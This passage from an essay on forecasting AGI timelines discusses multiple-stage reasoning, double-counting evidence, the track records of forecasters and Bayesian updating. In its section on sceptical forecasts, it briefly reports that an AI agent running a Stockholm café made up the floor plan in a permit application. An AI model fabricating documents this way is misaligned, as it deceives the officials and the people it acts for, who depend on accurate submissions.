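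Their rule also lowers forecasts that are close to certain. Suppose somebody would be 95% sure of AGI by 2030 if an argument about scaling were right, gives that argument a 70% chance of being right, and would otherwise say 20%. The forecast should be 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 73%. Optimists often leave out the case where the argument is wrong. They give a probability for what will follow once AI can learn on the job, but forget to multiply it by the chance that AI will be able to learn on the job by the forecast date.

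### Long chains and long lists

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by multiplying the probabilities of too many steps. The best-documented example of such a calculation is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, and he and Allyn-Feuer both said they were optimistic enough about AI to have built careers on it. The paper sets a very high bar for transformative AGI. The AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must already have deployed it at scale.

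| What has to happen by 2043 | Their probability, given the steps above | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
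| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Only the first two rows are about missing ideas, and after those the chance is still 24%. Nearly all of the fall from there to 0.4% comes from cost, robots, factories and politics, so the final figure is little evidence for or against the missing-step objection. Leaving out the robots, for a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive work, would raise that figure only to about 0.7%.

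The lowest figure, 16%, depends heavily on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure Cotra used for a person in her estimate of evolution's search. They give an 80% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 10,000 of theirs. Someone who preferred Cotra's figure would give this row a much higher probability.

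Yudkowsky named the general problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post written while Donald Trump was running for the Republican nomination. His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Trump needed to get through and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

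Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way tend to make three mistakes. They don't account for what success at the early stages would reveal about the later ones. They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. And they avoid probabilities near 100%, so adding stages can make anything look unlikely. With ten stages, 80% for each gives about 11% overall, and reaching 50% overall requires about 93% for each.

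The first mistake can make a large difference to an AGI forecast. Suppose AGI requires six abilities, and each has a 50% chance of arriving in time. If they are independent, the chance of getting all six is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. But suppose all six depend on a common factor, such as how far reinforcement learning carries over to work that computers can't score. If it carries over well, each ability has a 90% chance, and if it carries over badly, each has a 10% chance. If both cases are equally likely, each ability still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of getting all six rises to about 27%, because the first success would be good evidence that the others were coming.

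Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this criticism. They write that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they tried to imagine each step in a world where the earlier ones had succeeded. For example, they assumed that such a world would build chip factories much faster than ours but also face a higher risk of war. This is the right procedure, but as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, it's very hard to do well, because you have to imagine being surprised and then work out everything you should learn from the surprise.

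Yudkowsky goes too far when he recommends never reasoning in stages. Another commenter, who had made predictions for the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. This method is valid as long as the probabilities are right.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the reverse mistake, which optimists can make. They list many routes to AGI, such as bigger models, better reinforcement learning, AI-run research and brain emulation, and say that only one has to work. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But if most of them need the same missing ability, they will probably fail together, and the true chance may be nearer 10% than 65%.

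Both sides can also count the same progress, or lack of it, more than once. Suppose a better model raises benchmark scores, completes longer programming tasks and earns its developer more money. If you treated these as three independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if current methods are enough as if they are not, you would raise the probability that they are enough from 50% to 89%. If all three come from one improvement, the probability should rise only to 67%. A sceptic makes the same error by citing weak memory, poor long-term planning and an inability to run a shop as three separate failures when they may have one cause.

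In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin lists five developments that pointed to earlier AGI, including useful AI agents, fast-growing revenue and Anthropic's report that AI was speeding up its research. These overlap a good deal, since companies were paying for the agents and Anthropic's researchers were using them. His estimate moved by only about a year in total, which seems sensible.

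### If language models aren't the way, why soon?

Sceptics have a good argument about consistency. Many people brought their AGI dates forward because language models did so well. Some of them now say AGI will need an idea nobody has had yet, but keep the early date. If the new idea has little to do with language models, their success is no direct reason to expect it soon. Under the rule, that success raises the chance that current methods are enough. Someone who also uses it to raise the chance of a breakthrough has counted it twice.

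These people should go back to roughly what they would have forecast without language models, and then allow for whatever else has changed, which is quite a lot. Wiblin reports that the industry was on course to invest about $600 billion in AI during 2026, and that the world's available AI compute was tripling every year. Many more people work on AI than did ten years ago, and AI systems now write much of their code.

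Compute has also become cheap enough for people to test rival ideas at an interesting scale. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years. That many operations would cost about $1.4 million at the chip rental price assumed in the cost estimate for evolution's search. Nobody knows whether AGI needs more or less compute than a brain does, but a small company can now afford an experiment of that size.

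This is a real reply to the consistency argument, but anyone who uses it needs to say how far it should move the forecast. Suppose that without the boom in language models, you would have given the missing idea a 10% chance of turning up within ten years. If the boom doubles the pace of the search, ten years of searching cover what would have taken twenty, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If it triples the pace, the chance rises to 27%. Both are big increases, but in either case the idea would still be unlikely to turn up within ten years.

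Even a doubling may be an overestimate, because most of the new money goes into methods that already work. The boom also makes some research more expensive. According to Wiblin, the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by 50% after AI agents took off in December 2025. A university group with a rival idea has to compete for those chips with companies that sell language models.

However, the new idea may be something that can be added to a language model, as reinforcement learning was. Progress in language models would then bring AGI nearer, because less would remain to be done once somebody had the idea. The consistency argument works best against people like Byrnes, who expect a quite different kind of system. He avoids the inconsistency by giving a wide range of dates and basing it mostly on other grounds.

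### How good have the forecasts been?

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of progress with what Todd and others had predicted. Some of the forecasts came from a panel that included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events).

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
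|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
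| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major unsolved problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that allowing 6 to 18 months for whatever those leaders expected within six months would have given fairly accurate forecasts. His own least accurate forecast was in mathematics, where he had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

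These results are evidence against the view that AI forecasts are mostly hype. But they cover only 18 months, and many of the questions are about tasks a computer can score, which is where reinforcement learning works best. Several forecasts also missed for the same reason. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one, and the faster pace continued.

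Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. The median was also close on most of the other tests, but it was 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* covers a longer period. It checked 12 milestones from a 2016 survey of AI experts and found that the experts had dated six too early and six too late. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts since 2018.

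Some optimists have been wrong. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply. Marcus has also been wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

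*AI 2027* did rather well for such an aggressive scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used preliminary data in July to raise their estimate of measurable progress from about two-thirds of the scenario's pace to about 75%. The scenario's revenue figure was even too low. It had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

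None of these results directly tests a forecast of AGI. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Slow adoption may explain the difference, or the systems may still lack something that jobs require and tests don't.

### Sceptical forecasts that held up

A sceptical forecast is more impressive if it gives a reason for expecting AI to fail at some things and succeed at others. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, describes a slow scenario that does this. In it, reasoning models keep getting better at tidy problems with right and wrong answers, because developers can train them on these automatically. The models improve much less at messy work, so people have to pick out the tidy parts of their jobs for AI to do.

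This was close to what happened for the rest of that year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many people had expected that training models to reason would improve their other abilities too, as training them to follow instructions had. Instead, the models got much better at mathematics, logic and coding but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event.

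In July 2026 the gap was still large, according to Wiblin. Andon Labs had put an AI agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them, and made up the floor plan in its application for outdoor seating. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. A San Francisco shop run by another agent lost $30,000 in about three months, mostly to rent. Most new cafés run by people fail too, though usually over a longer period. On a new test that simulates a month of office work, the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

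But the slow scenario was wrong about agents. It predicted that commentators would still be announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030, but programmers began handing whole projects to agents in December 2025. Wiblin saw no progress by then on continual learning or on models of the physical world, which many people had thought agents would need. His best explanation is that more compute, data and reinforcement learning made each step reliable enough for long chains of steps to succeed. This is some of the strongest evidence that current methods can get past an obstacle without a new idea for removing it.

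Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked on AI for 50 years, has the longest record among the sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. Many readers thought they were very pessimistic. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says they have held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He reasons that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change happen at very different speeds, and that many people wrongly assume they all move at the same one.

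In one of those predictions, Brooks correctly forecast an idea without describing it, which is rare. He wrote that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that researchers had already published the key paper. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the transformer paper was already out when he wrote. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models.

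Brooks's record is weaker evidence about AGI than about machines in the physical world. He also grades his own predictions, and he uses the category "hemming and hawing" when a company seems to have done what he thought would take longer but hidden human helpers did part of the work. That category is reasonable, since people in control rooms do advise self-driving taxis, but it leaves him some room for judgement. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July, he retired the old tables partly because many things had gone in directions nobody expected. He now also forecasts that robots' hands will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

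Having a mechanism doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, doubted in 2025 that language models were the right tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) drops that objection because models have since solved important open problems in mathematics. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting competition. Cotra and Davidson's models of AI progress also had a mechanism. Astral Codex Ten reports that their forecasts were close on spending and the price of computing but much too low on the pace of algorithmic progress.

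The record as a whole is a good reason to expect fast progress wherever current methods already work, and so to raise the probability of AGI assuming those methods are enough. It is a weaker reason to think they are enough. It is of very little help in predicting how soon somebody will have a new idea if AGI needs one.

### What should change the forecast?

Evidence should move a forecast to the extent that one case makes it more likely than the other. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

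new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if current methods are enough ÷ chance of it if they aren't)

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to its model. This would be a good test of whether current methods are enough for AGI. Suppose it has a 60% chance of happening in 2027 if they are enough, because memory aids should be able to do it, and a 20% chance if they aren't. The result is three times as likely in the first case, so if it happened, somebody who began with even odds would move to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that current methods are enough. Using the earlier assumption that AGI has a 60% chance if current methods are enough and a 20% chance if they aren't, their AGI forecast would rise from 40% to 50%.

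If it didn't happen, the ratio would be 40% ÷ 80%, or one half, and both the chance that current methods are enough and the forecast would fall to 33%. If a success would be important evidence, its absence is evidence too.

The table gives some other observations, starting each time from even odds and a 40% forecast. The ratios are guesses, and readers may want to replace them with their own.

| Observation | Ratio | Chance that current methods are enough | Forecast |
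|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system asks an original research question or invents a concept, and other researchers build on it | 4 | 80% | 52% |
| Businesses run by AI agents compete profitably with ones run by people | 2 | 67% | 47% |
| Models nearly finish another test like ARC Prize's puzzle games | 1.1 | 52% | 41% |
| By the end of 2028, AI is far better at mathematics and coding but hardly better at messy work | 1/3 | 25% | 30% |
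| Overall ability stalls for 18 months although labs keep adding compute | 1/4 | 20% | 28% |

Another beaten benchmark gets a low ratio because sceptics such as Benson-Tilt already expect it. A result is stronger evidence when nobody trained the system to produce it. Wiblin says sudden insights into mathematical problems would change his mind more than AI's refutation of the unit distance conjecture did, since the AI got there by working through known techniques. Labs don't directly reward sudden insights, so these would suggest that a more general ability was developing. The strange new code in the Unique Games proof may be a sign of such an ability, but somebody would need to study how the model arrived at it.

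He would also like to know whether AI is improving faster at tidy tasks or at messy ones. If performance on messy tasks is catching up, training on checkable problems may be enough to master the messy ones too. Nobody has a scale that measures both kinds of task, so people on each side can interpret a café that loses money however they like.

Some discoveries would prove the sceptics right and still raise the forecast. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* argues that AGI within three or four years would probably take at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models. Suppose a lab announced one tomorrow that solved continual learning with a new idea that scaling clearly could not have produced. The chance that the old methods were enough would drop to zero. But if AGI had needed two new ideas, it would now need only one, and under Alexander's rule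 with a two-year delay, the chance of AGI within ten years would rise from 22% to 47%. Someone who had forecast 40% should then raise their forecast to 47%, even though they were wrong about current methods.
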